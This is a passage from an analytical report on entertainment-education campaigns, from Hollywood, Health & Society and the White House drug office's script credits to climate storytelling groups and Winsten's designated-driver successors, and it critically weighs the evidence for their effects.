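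The evidence on the two breast cancer stories is weaker. Hether and colleagues surveyed the same 599 women before the *ER* story, after it, and again after the *Grey's Anatomy* episode. Each story had a modest effect on knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, and women who saw both changed most. But only 7 per cent of the women, about 40, had seen all three episodes, and they had chosen to watch. Fewer than one in ten people invited to each survey responded. Hether and colleagues also counted a more favourable view of preventive mastectomy as a success, although most women don't carry the mutation and have no reason to consider the operation.

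Repetition probably helps. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that found a small overall effect, which was larger when people saw the material more than once. Most of the studies in that earlier review were observational, so people who were already interested may account for some of this. HH&S can't easily provide repetition anyway, because it can't make two series cover the same subject in the same month.

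### What viewers did

The best evidence that a storyline changed behaviour comes from telephone records. In August 2001 the soap opera *The Bold and the Beautiful* ran a story in which a young man learns he has HIV and tells his fiancée. The programme showed the national AIDS hotline's number after two episodes. *Increases in Calls to the CDC National STD and AIDS Hotline* (Kennedy, O'Leary and colleagues, 2004) reports that attempted calls rose sharply on both days in the hour during and just after the broadcast. Noar and Kennedy add that the increases were larger than those during a week-long advertising campaign that year, or after AIDS information on *60 Minutes*, which had a much larger audience.

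Three of the five researchers worked for the CDC and one for the Lear Center, so they were partly evaluating their own programme. But telephone records are less open to biased interpretation than a survey would be, and the timing also makes other explanations unlikely.

It is less clear how much of the increase came from the story. The CDC describes an announcement featuring Tony, so viewers got a story, a familiar face and a number to call together. The story probably mattered, because Green's team found no sharp rise in calls when they put hotline numbers on ordinary telenovelas. The measured effect lasted about an hour each time, and a call doesn't show that anyone got tested or used a condom.

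Most other studies rely on what viewers say about themselves. Hether and colleagues asked women whether they had booked a screening or talked to someone about breast cancer because they had seen the episodes. Similar questions produced doubtful answers in Tanzania. Noar and Kennedy report that men in online chat rooms who had seen an *ER* story about syphilis were more likely than those who hadn't to say they intended to get screened, but men already worried about syphilis may have been more likely to watch.

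The organ donation studies suggest what kind of scene might work. *Motivating Television Viewers to Become Organ Donors*, which McKenzie-Mohr & Associates summarise, draws on a survey of 4,473 viewers. People who saw an episode like "Harvest", in which main characters discuss why donation matters, were more willing to become donors than people who saw episodes with weaker messages. Morgan, Movius and Cody found that viewers who weren't donors were more likely to decide to become one if characters explained how they had signed up. This fits Bandura's account of modelling. But willingness and decisions reported in an online survey are much weaker evidence than the donation cards that viewers of *Hum Log* signed.

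Recent research by the Norman Lear Center has similar limits. The Center surveyed and interviewed viewers of *The Pitt*, a hospital drama on HBO Max, and concluded that the series was prompting them to act on organ donation and end-of-life planning. Nearly 90 per cent of viewers said it exposed problems such as understaffing, but this is their opinion of the programme, not evidence that it changed their behaviour. Viewers' own accounts also can't establish what they would have done without the series.

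A larger project examined 13 series with mental health stories. USC Annenberg's *New research finds an increase in positive portrayals of mental health* reports that viewers knew more, felt less stigma towards people in treatment and were more willing to seek help. The centre's research partner was Showtime/MTV Entertainment Studios, and most of the series came from channels owned by its parent company. The partner therefore had an obvious interest in the findings, though this doesn't make them wrong.

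### Counting episodes

According to the CDC, between January 2001 and September 2006 writers made more than 700 enquiries and over 400 episodes contained public health information. By 2024 Hollywood, Health & Society was reporting 4,800 enquiries and 2,600 aired storylines. Writers can get information elsewhere, so these numbers are good evidence that they find the service useful, but the numbers don't measure its impact on viewers.

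A writer who calls HH&S usually has a story already. Without HH&S, the story would probably still go ahead, either with a mistake in it or with the same facts from another doctor. The effect of the advice is the difference between that version and the one that aired. The advice might have removed a dangerous myth or only corrected the name of a drug.

Studies of viewers don't isolate the effect of advice to writers. Even a perfect trial of a *Grey's Anatomy* episode would measure the effect of the whole episode, including everything its writers would have written anyway. To measure the advice's effect, researchers could compare early drafts with finished scripts, or invite a random half of interested writing teams to a panel and compare their later episodes with the other half's.

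### The White House drug office

While the CDC was answering writers' questions, the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy was rewarding television networks for anti-drug scripts. In 1997 Congress approved $1 billion over five years for the office's anti-drug advertising. For every advertisement the office bought, a network had to provide another of equal value for free. The networks disliked selling time at what amounted to half price, so in 1998 the office let them meet part of this obligation with anti-drug storylines, which freed airtime they could sell to other advertisers.

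Salon's *Prime-time propaganda* (2000) exposed the arrangement and reported that the office valued an approved half-hour episode at three 30-second advertisements on the same show, and an approved hour at five. *ER* alone earned NBC $1.4 million in airtime. Alan Levitt, the official in charge of the campaign, put the networks' total benefit at nearly $25 million.

The office and its contractors also read some scripts before broadcast. A script for the comedy *Smart Guy* originally portrayed two young people taking drugs or drinking at a party as cool and popular. After a contractor objected, the programme showed them as losers hiding in a utility room. Salon spoke to about 20 writers, producers and production executives, and with perhaps one exception none of them had known about the money.

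The office's deputy director, Donald Vereen, told Congress in February 2000 that the office had never intruded in the creative process and that no money was involved in the credits (House Committee on Commerce, *The White House, the Networks and TV Censorship*, 2000). But airtime that a network can resell is worth money, and Levitt had told Salon that the office was offering "a financial incentive".

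ABC's evidence at the same hearing suggests that the arrangement varied between networks. ABC had met 88 per cent of its first obligation with public service announcements, and had submitted its dramas only after broadcasting them. When the office asked in 1999 to see scripts in advance, ABC refused and stopped using storylines for credit. Its representative said the relationship had cost the network at least $50 million in lost revenue. ABC therefore had much less reason to change a script than readers might infer from Salon's overall figure.

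After the exposé, the office began reviewing programmes only after they had aired, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *White House issues new guidelines for reviewing TV scripts* (2000). It abandoned the credits in May 2001, according to Salon's *The quiet death of prime-time propaganda* (2001).

### Disclosure and covert persuasion

American broadcasters must tell viewers when someone has paid for what they are watching, and who paid. NORML, which campaigns to reform marijuana laws, complained that the networks had broken this rule. The FCC (2000), the federal regulator of broadcasting, agreed that the credits counted as payment. But the drug office had never promised a credit before an episode's first broadcast, and it had turned down a significant number of submissions, so the networks could not be sure of being paid. Largely for that reason, the FCC found no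 violation for first broadcasts. It told the networks to identify the office in future when they repeated an episode that had already earned a credit and they expected another.

Broadcasters usually don't have to announce that they received free advice. The FCC's ruling discusses the example of a university that provides a professor to lecture on a programme, which is close to what HH&S does. The rules are stricter for controversial subjects. Davis Wright Tremaine (2007), a law firm, describes a case in which a station received a free tape of a discussion about the No Child Left Behind education law and still had to identify the tape's source. That case involved a finished programme, so it doesn't settle what a broadcaster would have to tell viewers after a writer took advice on a contested policy. These broadcasting rules don't cover streaming services, which now carry much of the drama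 HH&S advises on.

A campaign that obeys the law can still be open to the charge of covert persuasion. Philip Palmgreen, a communication researcher who helped design the drug office's campaign, told Salon that viewers absorbed in a good story argue back less. This helps campaigners, but a viewer might reasonably object to it.

HH&S has a good defence against the comparison with the drug office. It advises writers directly, and they know where the advice comes from and lose nothing by ignoring it. The drug office gave networks money for promoting its message, and the scriptwriters usually didn't know about the arrangement. A writer can judge an expert's advice on its merits much more easily than a network can judge a script that is worth half a million dollars in airtime.

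But HH&S is more than a neutral source of facts. In 2015, speaking about similar work at a centre she had since founded, de Castro Buffington said that "of course we choose the expert" and that this gave her some influence over the discussion, but she insisted that the work was "not message placement". In 2001, Salon quoted a CDC description of its Hollywood grant programme that included "coordinating strategic placement of public health storylines and messages". Salon didn't name a recipient, but the grant's purpose closely matches the work of HH&S. The CDC may have wanted placement, while the people dealing with writers knew that writers would resist it.

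Viewers also haven't consented to the advice, even if the writer has. Few people would mind learning that a doctor had checked a scene about HIV transmission. They might feel differently about advice on abortion, immigration or gun violence, which HH&S also covers, because accurate facts don't settle what the law should be. A credit at the end of an episode could name the adviser and the funder without spoiling the story, and viewers could still reconsider what they had seen. The WB network credited the drug office with "technical guidance" on two episodes, but the FCC noted that this didn't tell viewers about the payment.

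### Who pays for HH&S

Hollywood, Health & Society (HH&S) is free to writers and funded entirely by grants. In 2024 it listed the CDC, the Gates Foundation and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation among its past and present funders. Although the programme grew out of writers' weariness with advocacy groups, the list also included several organisations with policy aims, such as the Plastic Pollution Coalition, the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

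The 2026 awards announcement names only four past and present funders: the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the California Health Care Foundation, Caring Across Generations and a clinical research institute in Southern California. It presents them as examples, and it omits the Gates Foundation as well as the CDC. Neither list separates current funders from former ones, so they don't establish whether the CDC was still paying for any of the work in 2025 or 2026. A yearly list of who funded which topic would settle this. Writers who call about plastic or AI could also use it to see who funds the advice they get.

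## What climate campaigns adopted and what they left out

The Environmental Media Association (EMA) applied Jay Winsten's way of working with Hollywood to the environment. Most of its founders were wives of Hollywood executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An Awards Show With a Social Conscience* (1991), so few campaigns have had better access. Winsten had needed Grant Tinker's help to reach executives.

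EMA asked writers, directors and producers for an hour of their time. It brought an expert on a subject such as toxic waste and offered to check facts for anyone who later wanted to write about it. By June 1991 it had met people from 42 television programmes. The founders didn't intend to suggest plots, so this was writer consultation, almost ten years before HH&S.

EMA later moved towards inserted messages. E Magazine's *Subliminal Messages* reports that EMA, by its tenth year, was giving writers a briefing book with story ideas on ten subjects, including climate change. In one, a couple climb to a spectacular view for a romantic moment and find that smog has hidden it. EMA chose the messages, though writers could ignore the suggestions.

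EMA expected at most 50 entries for its first awards, in 1991, and received 110. The Los Angeles Times called any estimate of how many of these programmes EMA had influenced "speculative". One award later came with $10,000 for the winning episode's writer. The Turner Foundation sponsored another award for stories about population, which was also the subject of the prizes David Poindexter's colleagues had offered in 1972.

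The awards may have steered writers away from behaviour that viewers could copy. The comedy *Home Improvement* was nominated for a segment about putting a brick in a toilet to save water, which viewers could do at home. Its producer, Bruce Ferber, was embarrassed to be up against shows about the destruction of the planet, so he came back with a story that included a description of emissions trading, which hardly any viewers could take part in, and won.

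### Why recycling suited television

EMA's best-known subject was recycling. Koh and Yatsko point out that recycling, like the designated driver, was sharply defined and easy to depict. A character can finish a drink and drop the can into a recycling bin in two seconds, without dialogue, in a comedy or a murder mystery. A viewer who has a bin can do the same that evening without anyone else's agreement.

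EMA supplied recycling containers as props, and tracked down the bins used in the city where the story was set so that residents would recognise them. Actors recorded greetings and radio spots for 1-800-CLEANUP, a national environmental hotline. Viewers who wanted to act could therefore call the hotline, and a growing number had a lorry collect their cans.

Showing recycling also avoided blaming anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Planet Hollywood* describes what happened when the adventure series *MacGyver* made an episode about the dangers of pesticides to farm workers. The network, ABC, would not approve the script until experts on both sides had seen it. In a scene about cancer clusters, a character had to say there was no proof that chemicals were the cause. Grape growers still organised a letter-writing campaign after the broadcast. A producer who had been through that might well prefer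 to show recycling.

### Did television make recycling a norm?

Koh and Yatsko write that after popular characters began recycling and pressing others to do so, the idea "spread like wildfire and became a cultural norm". Elissa Wolfson, managing editor of E Magazine, similarly told the Los Angeles Times in the early 1990s that recycling had become a major part of people's lives largely because of the media. Neither claim comes with figures.

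The figures for kerbside collection suggest a simpler explanation. The Clinton White House's *Solid Waste*, a chapter of a government report on the environment, counts 7,375 kerbside programmes in 1995, about seven times as many as in 1988, which implies roughly 1,050 in 1988. The Container Recycling Institute's *Aluminum Can Recycling and Access to Curbside Recycling* puts the number at 2,711 in 1990. The number of programmes had therefore more than doubled between 1988 and 1990, when EMA was a year old.

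Local governments had strong reasons of their own to collect recycling. The number of landfills fell from 7,683 in 1986 to 3,581 in 1995, and the average fee for dumping a ton of waste rose from $8.20 to $32.19 in about the same period. By 1995, 40 states had comprehensive laws on recycling or waste reduction, and many required people to separate their rubbish. Macauley and Walls's *Solid Waste Policy* attributes the interest in kerbside collection to landfill closures, local opposition to new sites, and a surge in public environmentalism. Television could have contributed to the surge in environmentalism, but it did not cause the landfill closures.

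Recycling rates are also hard to reconcile with a norm that had spread rapidly. Between 1990 and 1999, the number of Americans with kerbside collection rose from 37 million to 133 million. Yet the recycling rate for aluminium cans peaked at 65 per cent in 1992 and fell to 55 per cent by 1999. The rate for plastic soft-drink bottles fell from 37.5 per cent in 1994 to 22.8 per cent. Rates can fall because people buy more bottles or drink them away from home, so people may have kept using their kerbside bins as before. But if television had created a strong general habit, we would expect people to have recycled those bottles too.

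Neither Koh and Yatsko nor Wolfson compares towns with and without kerbside collection, which would have been more informative. In 1999 just over half of Americans still had no kerbside collection, but they watched the same programmes as everyone else. If television was the main cause, recycling should have risen in their towns too. Most likely, local governments made recycling easy, and television helped make it look ordinary to people who had just received a bin.

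Whatever television contributed to recycling, the habit didn't lead to others. In *Recycling and the Dampening of Concern*, Ungar (1998) asked why people who told pollsters they were very worried about the environment did so little beyond recycling. He examined newspapers, prime-time television, books and pamphlets, and found their discussion of how people might change their lives so limited that he thought it fatally undermined the environmental cause. He mainly blamed the influence of large organisations, though he attributed the emphasis on small steps more to consumers. Kathryn Montgomery, the media scholar who had studied the *Maude* affair, told the Los Angeles Times that television made environmental problems too simple and too personal, and that viewers might come to think "we've taken care of all the problems".

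EMA later had success with another single, visible choice when it persuaded celebrities to arrive at awards shows in a hybrid Toyota Prius instead of a limousine. In UCLA's *Q&A with Debbie Levin, architect of green cars' red carpet moment*, EMA's chief executive recalls that agents and business managers rang her to get their clients higher up the waiting list. Levin worked with a man who owned the Toyota dealerships in Hollywood and Santa Monica, so anyone she persuaded knew where to buy the car. But the people ringing her were a tiny and unusual part of the public, and the campaign took place on red carpets rather than in drama.

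### HH&S, Good Energy and the Directors Guild

Hollywood, Health & Society (HH&S) started its climate work with the salons at the Lears' home, then used the methods it already used for health. Its *Climate Crisis* offers writers fact sheets on subjects such as the Paris climate agreement. In June 2023, HH&S took television and film writers on a "Toxic Tour", a bus trip to fossil fuel and plastic pollution sites around Los Angeles. It has also run short film contests, one for horror films about plastic and another for films of up to 60 seconds about a future without plastic.

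Most of this is writer consultation, since nobody on the bus tour had to write anything. But HH&S organised the tour and the horror contest with the Plastic Pollution Coalition, an advocacy group that HH&S has listed among its funders. Any idea a writer took from the tour would probably be one the coalition wanted.

Good Energy began with a consulting job in 2018, when its founder, the climate campaigner Anna Jane Joyner, advised the political drama *Madam Secretary*, which had a character inspired by her work. According to Good Energy, she saw how Hollywood had driven change before, for example by popularising the term "designated driver". She then interviewed writers, directors, producers and executives, and found them eager to take up climate change but afraid of alienating or boring people. She founded the organisation in 2019.

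In *Scriptnotes, Episode 547* (2022), an episode of John August's podcast for screenwriters, Joyner describes what Good Energy recommends. The easiest changes are to the set, such as solar panels on a roof or an electric stove in a kitchen. Passing remarks by characters the audience already likes come next, and then whole storylines. Good Energy also offers to run workshops in writers' rooms. This is writer consultation with a good deal of insertion, because a campaign is asking existing programmes to include the solar panels and the remarks.

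The Directors Guild of America, the union for film and television directors, used the designated driver as a precedent in an article for its members, *Get Smart and Lead for a Sustainable Future* (2024). The article credits storylines in *Cheers* with making designated drivers a widespread practice that saves lives. It encourages directors to insert messages through climate mentions, climate-friendly behaviour and characters with relevant jobs. It refers them for writer consultation to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that reviews scripts and connects storytellers with scientists.

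These retellings of the designated-driver story omit a lot and get some facts wrong. E Magazine cites the Harvard campaign to explain why EMA's president believed in her work despite having no hard data, but dates it to 1980, eight years too early. The DGA gives all the credit to a single sitcom. E Magazine, the DGA and Good Energy all leave out the advertisements that the networks ran alongside the scripts. A climate campaigner who knew only these versions could easily conclude that a few scripts had produced the campaign's results on their own.

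Joyner told August that showing climate-friendly objects on screen works "because it's worked with smoking". In the same conversation, Quinn Emmett, a screenwriter who helped with Good Energy's playbook, pointed out that smoking also declined because of warning labels, lawsuits and bans in restaurants.

### From behaviour to presence

Winsten wanted people to choose a sober driver, whereas Good Energy wants climate change to be present in stories of every genre, which is a goal for scripts rather than for viewers' behavior.

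| Campaign | Form | What viewers were meant to do | What the campaign or others counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ven Conmigo* | Designed drama | Enrol in a literacy class | Enrolments |
| Harvard Alcohol Project | Inserted message | Choose a sober driver | Designated drivers, drivers who had been drinking, deaths |
| EMA on recycling | Inserted message and writer consultation | Put cans and paper in the bin | Programmes briefed, award entries |
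| HH&S on climate | Mainly writer consultation | Nothing specific | Mentions in scripts, plastic items on screen |
| Good Energy | Writer consultation and inserted message | Nothing specific, though it hopes they will talk about climate | Mentions in scripts, films that acknowledge climate change |
| DGA | Inserted message, with referrals for writer consultation | Various climate-friendly behaviours | No measure given |

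The main count of climate mentions is *A Glaring Absence* (Giaccardi, Rogers and Rosenthal, 2022), a Norman Lear Center study supported by Good Energy. The researchers searched 37,453 scripts of television episodes and films from 2016 to 2020 for 36 terms, such as "global warming", "fracking" and "solar energy". Only 1,046 scripts, or 2.8 per cent, contained any of them, and 0.6 per cent contained "climate change". The word "dog" came up almost 13 times as often as all 36 terms together.

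The 2.8 per cent figure is only a rough measure of climate's presence in scripts. Giaccardi and colleagues didn't check whether each mention related to climate, so a superhero's promise to "save the planet" would count. A search for these terms can also easily miss the solar panels and electric stoves that Good Energy recommends, because nobody needs to mention them. The figure could therefore stay the same even if every Hollywood production took Joyner's simplest advice.

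Only 8 per cent of the mentions, about 140 in five years, came up alongside something an individual could do, and these were spread over every kind of climate action. The Harvard campaign got more than 160 episodes in four seasons, all on the same subject. Giaccardi and colleagues recognised the problem and recommended that writers show actions people can take. They also called it crucial to build viewers' belief that change is possible, which is close to Bandura's self-efficacy. But in the headline figure Good Energy chose, a mention that shows something people can do counts the same as a joke about melting ice caps.

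Climate campaigners have kept most of Winsten's approach to Hollywood. They meet writers in person through salons, site visits and workshops, offer access to experts, give awards, and treat writers with respect. Emmett said that Good Energy took care never to tell writers they weren't doing a good enough job, and that it would be happy "if one line prompts you to include one line".

The campaigners left out the focus on a single action. Good Energy suggests solar panels, electric stoves, electric cars and reusable water bottles, among other things, and doesn't ask writers to concentrate on any of them. This makes it harder to link a story to a service. Sabido could broadcast the address of a literacy centre and EMA could point viewers to a bin, but when a character worries about the weather, there is no single place to send viewers.

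The Norman Lear Center's *Climate Change & Storytelling* reports on a study of *Extrapolations*, an Apple TV+ drama set in a future damaged by climate change. Viewers felt the series had shaped their knowledge and attitudes, and the report says it inspired some to act. The study had no comparison group, and people who choose to watch a whole series about climate change probably cared about it already. The Harvard campaign also lacked a comparison group, but the Tanzanian and Nigerian studies of designed dramas offered a better model.

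### The case for ending silence

One reason campaigners treat the presence of climate change in fiction as a goal in itself is realism. In an Associated Press report summarised in The Daily Climate's *Researchers aim to boost climate change themes in Hollywood movies*, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson of Colby College objects that most films portray a world that is now "history or fantasy". He and his colleagues had examined 250 films from 2013 to 2022 and found that fewer than 10 per cent acknowledged climate change. If the complaint is that fiction misrepresents the world, the right measure is how often it does so, and campaigners don't have to show any effect on viewers.

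Joyner's other argument does depend on stories affecting their audience. She cites Yale research in which 75 per cent of American adults were at least cautiously concerned about climate change, but very few talked about it in daily life. People also underestimated how much those around them cared. A character who mentions climate change in passing could correct that mistake and make the subject easier to raise. Emmett thinks elections and legislation matter most, but that politicians usually act only after social norms have changed.

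This is a reasonable theory, and it avoids the problem Ungar and Montgomery described, in which people recycle and consider the matter closed. Joyner also believes that shaming people about plastic straws and flights makes them disengage and suits the fossil fuel industry. But talking about climate change is a behaviour, and researchers could measure it as easily as hotline calls. They could cut one remark from an episode and show the two versions to randomly chosen groups. A week later, they could ask everyone whether they had brought up the subject and how worried they thought their neighbours were, neither of which can be learned from a count of mentions.

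A count also doesn't show that audiences want climate stories. Giaccardi and colleagues found that nearly half of the people they surveyed wanted them, but the survey included only people whose views on climate ranged from cautious to alarmed. It excluded Americans who doubt or dismiss the problem. When respondents were asked for recent examples of climate stories, one of the two most common answers was *2012*, a disaster film that is not about climate change.

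### Where the groups stand in 2026

Good Energy now has a second measure, the Climate Reality Check, developed with Schneider-Mayerson. A film passes if climate change exists in its story and a character knows about it. According to NPR correspondent Veltman (2024), a character's silent reaction to a headline about climate change is enough.

Good Energy applies the test each year to Oscar-nominated feature films set on Earth in roughly the present day. The pass rate was 23 per cent in 2024, 10 per cent in 2025 and 31 per cent in 2026 (mxdwn, 2026). Joyner told Veltman that she hoped half of all contemporary films and television shows would acknowledge climate change by 2027. The 2026 rate is a record, but it represents five films out of 16, so one film more or less would change it by about six points. The five include *Jurassic World Rebirth*, according to Ethos' *Hollywood Is Finally Facing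 the Climate Crisis Head-On* (2026). Applying the test also involves some judgement. Good Good Good's *A record number of Oscar-nominated films acknowledge climate change this year* (2026) would have passed *One Battle After Another* as well.

The 31 per cent can't be compared with the earlier 2.8 per cent, which came from a word search of mostly ordinary television. The Lear Center's climate page lists no repeat of that search, although Joyner said in 2022 that the measuring would continue.

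The objects and habits shown on screen don't seem to have changed much. Researchers at UCLA (2020) watched 425 hours of television and found few sustainable behaviours, most of them as ordinary as using washable plates at home. After three decades of EMA's work, recent shows had no more of these behaviours than older ones. In August 2026 The Irish Times reported, in *Bit parts for climate in script and song could help war on fossil fuels*, that clean technologies still rarely feature in popular entertainment, with a few recent exceptions.

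The Environmental Media Association (EMA) now also works on how productions are made. Its Green Seal, which Real Leaders' *Hollywood Rolls Out the Green Carpet* credits to Levin, goes to environmentally responsible productions. In June 2026 the *EMA Blog* explained how *Jackass: Best and Last*, a film of stunts and pranks, earned a gold seal. Such a seal can reduce a production's waste without teaching viewers anything. The blog also comments on what appears on screen, and in May 2026 it complained that *The Pitt* had taken up many social issues but was cold towards climate change.

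New awards keep appearing. *Spirit Awards Launch Robert Redford Environmental Vision Award for Narrative Features, TV* (2026) reports that Film Independent, which runs the Spirit Awards, and the Redford Center will honour a film or television drama with environmental themes. Redford gave the keynote speech at EMA's first awards ceremony, 35 years earlier.

The Television Academy's *New Strategies for Complex Climate Storytelling* (2026), a workshop held that July, departed further from the public health model. Jessie Keyt, who heads screenwriting at New York University's Tisch School, argued there that conventional story structure works against climate stories because it centres on a hero and makes effects proportional to causes. Sabido's method relies on both, but Keyt's objection has some force because one person's actions have no noticeable effect on the climate. A grandfather who gives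 up his car will not see a cooler summer as a result, whereas one who learns to read can read his granddaughter's letters.

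## Which conditions explain the successes

Climate campaigners who cite the designated driver are arguing from precedent. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Earlier campaigns changed what people did, and the entertainment in them caused some of the change.
2. They managed it because certain conditions held.
3. The same conditions hold for the new issue.

So a similar campaign on the new issue should get similar results.

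Campaigners who want to show that entertainment caused some of the change need evidence that the stories achieved something laws, services and advertisements would not have achieved anyway. That evidence is reasonable for family planning in Tanzania but weak for recycling. They also need to study failures as well as successes to show that the conditions mattered, because a condition that was just as common among the failures doesn't explain the successes. If they want to apply the conditions to a new issue, they need definitions strict enough that the issue could fail to meet them. Jay Winsten gives "the timing was right" as one reason for his own success, but this is not strict enough as it stands, because anyone can say it of a campaign that worked.

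### Seven conditions

Winsten has published nearly the same list of reasons twice, in HuffPost and through the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Three of the ten reasons in Harvard's version are that his team chose a positive slogan, avoided public relations agencies and kept reminding writers of the campaign. Any campaign can do these things, so they don't help in judging whether an issue is suitable. The rest mostly concern the issue itself and the people who took it up.

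Both versions omit two important conditions. The first is Sabido's requirement that services already exist, which he repeats in his chapter in Frank and Falzone. Winsten could easily overlook this because a designated driver needs only some friends and a car. The second is the size of the television audience, which Winsten began to stress in interviews after that audience had fragmented.

Combining the two men's requirements gives seven conditions:

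- Action: one sentence can tell viewers what to do, and doing it costs them little time, money or standing with their friends.
- Service: someone who decides to act can do so within days, using a class, clinic, product or setting already within reach.
- Agreement: most people accept the goal, and no powerful group is fighting it.
- Concern: other people have already spent years persuading the public that the problem is serious.
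- Channels: a handful of broadcasters reach most of the intended audience.
- Script: a line, a prop or a short exchange can carry the message without changing the plot.
- Insiders: somebody whom producers already trust has a reason of their own to push the project.

Sabido and Winsten both treat agreement on the message as a condition for success, and Sabido secured it in writing before he began. Winsten's other condition, that the message need only a small part of a script, doesn't explain Sabido's successes, because Sabido wanted a whole serial.

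### "Squash It!"

After the designated driver campaign, Winsten's centre tried similar methods on other problems. These later campaigns are useful comparisons because the issue changed while the organisers and many of their contacts stayed the same.

The first was youth violence. According to the Harvard Center for Health Communication's *"Squash It!" Campaign*, black teenage boys in Boston told focus groups how a wrong look between two groups of friends could become a fight. Sometimes one group's leader realized that the others might be armed and that whoever lost would be back the next day, so he would tell his friends to "squash it", and they would leave. The campaign began in 1994 and tried to make this response more common.

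In a national survey, a large majority of urban teenagers said that most people they knew would think it almost impossible to walk away from a confrontation without fighting. But large majorities also said they themselves thought walking away showed strength. Some may have been telling researchers what adults like to hear. If they meant it, though, the norm depended partly on a mistaken belief about what other people thought, which television could correct.

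Nine series carried the message, including *ER* and *Beverly Hills, 90210*. MTV made advertisements with rap artists, and the professional basketball and football leagues made others with players. Between 1995 and 1997, the share of African-American youths who said they used the phrase "squash it" to get out of a potentially violent confrontation rose from 48 to 60 per cent. The first survey came after the launch, so there is no baseline. As with "designated driver", some people may also have been using a new name for an old habit. Harvard credits the fall in youth violence by the late 1990s to all the decade's prevention efforts together, but violent crime by adults fell in the same years.

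Harvard moved on from the campaign in 1997 and switched to recruiting mentors. Students at its public forums had said they badly needed mentors, and the organisers wondered what positive alternative society was offering to young people who walked away. The Communication Initiative's *'Squash It'* describes having somewhere to go afterwards as an important part of the project, so the organisers had seen the need, but they evidently decided that too little was on offer. A large randomised trial of the mentoring programme Big Brothers Big Sisters had also just shown good results.

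### Mentoring

The Harvard Center for Health Communication's *Harvard Mentoring Project* describes a campaign with even more famous supporters than the designated driver campaign had. General Colin Powell was its lead spokesperson, and all the major broadcast networks and 45 cable networks took part. In 2005, staff of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which helped pay for the campaign, credited the campaign with attracting more than $200 million in donated airtime and other exposure.

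Harvard reports that the number of young people in formal mentoring programmes rose from about 300,000 in 1997 to more than 3 million in 2005. The two figures seem to count different things, so they are weak evidence of a tenfold rise, which would make this the most successful campaign of all. MENTOR, the nonprofit that ran the campaign with Harvard, gives 300,000 as an estimate for the early 1990s, and only for young people facing risks. The later figure probably comes from *Mentoring in America 2005* (2006), a survey that found 3 million adults in formal one-to-one mentoring relationships with young people. That was 19 per cent more than in 2002, or about half a million extra mentors. This is the only like-for-like comparison among these numbers, and it shows a useful increase but not what caused it.

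Other surveys make the trend look flatter. *Volunteers Mentoring Youth* (Foster-Bey, Dietz and Grimm, 2006) counted 11.5 million mentors in 2005, nearly four times as many, because it used a census survey that let people decide what mentoring meant. *Trends in Volunteer Mentoring in the United States* (Raposa, Dietz and Rhodes, 2018) followed the same survey over about a decade and found that mentoring rates stayed roughly level. Volunteering in general was declining, so the campaign may have kept mentoring from falling too.

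The most likely obstacle was how much viewers were asked to do. Volunteers who mentored gave a median of 80 hours a year to volunteer work of all kinds, twice the median for other volunteers. Many programmes were short of volunteers and had long waiting lists of young people, so a willing viewer would have had little trouble finding a place. In 2023 MENTOR still found that 40 per cent of young people grow up without a mentor.

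The Society for Research in Child Development's *Youth Mentoring Programs* reports that as many as half of mentoring relationships end early, and that many programmes have responded by reducing the time commitment and the number of meetings. Yet research finds that longer and more intensive relationships do more good. Campaigns that ask for a modest action face the same difficulty. They can always ask for less, but past some point the action no longer does much about the problem.

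### Distracted driving and the lost audience

Winsten's hardest case was drivers who use their phones. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that he planned to enlist Hollywood against distracted driving, as he had against drunk driving. Harvard eventually set the campaign's launch for April 2021, with General Motors among the funders, according to the Harvard Center for Health Communication's *Project Look Out*.

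He knew it would be difficult. In an interview with Kunkle (2017), in *This Harvard professor is an evangelical for shame*, he pointed out that most people drink only now and then but carry a phone all the time. No group like MADD had made using a phone while driving shameful, and people he met at parties laughed and told him they did it too. Videos of terrible crashes drew millions of views, but viewers thought, "That's not me". The Harvard Gazette's *Reeling in rising distracted driving deaths* (2019) adds that bans on texting are hard to enforce, because a driver can tell the police he was entering directions. Drivers already had the means to act, since phones can silence their own notifications, but only about 5 per cent used the feature.

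Surveys found that large majorities of drivers were afraid of being hit by a distracted driver, so Winsten decided to tell drivers to keep scanning the road for threats, which nobody can do while reading a message. The idea was ingenious, but scanning is harder to portray than the designated driver was. An audience can see a character refuse a drink, but can't easily see whether she is scanning properly, and a driver never reaches the point of having done it. The campaign also asked passengers to speak up when a driver looked at a phone, which suits television much better because a child in the back seat can do it in one line.

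The later figures on phone use conflict. The National Safety Council's *Distracted Driving* reports that the share of drivers seen handling a device rose from 2.2 per cent in 2015 to 4.5 per cent in 2024, though fatal crashes involving distraction fell by nearly 9 per cent. Cambridge Mobile Telematics' *Distracted Driving Fell 8.6% in 2024* found that time spent handling phones fell by 11.3 per cent in 2024, to below its pre-pandemic level, but the drivers the company monitors may not be typical. None of these figures measures who saw Project Look Out, so they don't show that the campaign failed, but they aren't evidence that it worked either.

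Winsten also blamed the loss of his former audience. In the late 1980s, he told Kunkle, someone with a friend at each of the three networks could hope to reach 75 per cent of the American public in prime time on any evening. That figure is probably too high for a single evening, when many people weren't watching television, but no campaign could now come close to it through three networks. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Putting the brakes on distracted driving* (2016), he gave the example of the Ice Bucket Challenge, an online stunt that raised a great deal of money for research into a nerve disease. It held the world's attention for a month or two in 2014 and drew far less when the organisers repeated it a year later, whereas norms take years, and sometimes decades, to change.

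In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Developing Media Messages That Save Lives*, he proposed a series of short bursts of publicity across many channels at once. His old centre has since begun working with social media creators, according to the Harvard Center for Health Communication's *CHC Annual Impact Report 2023-2024* (2024).

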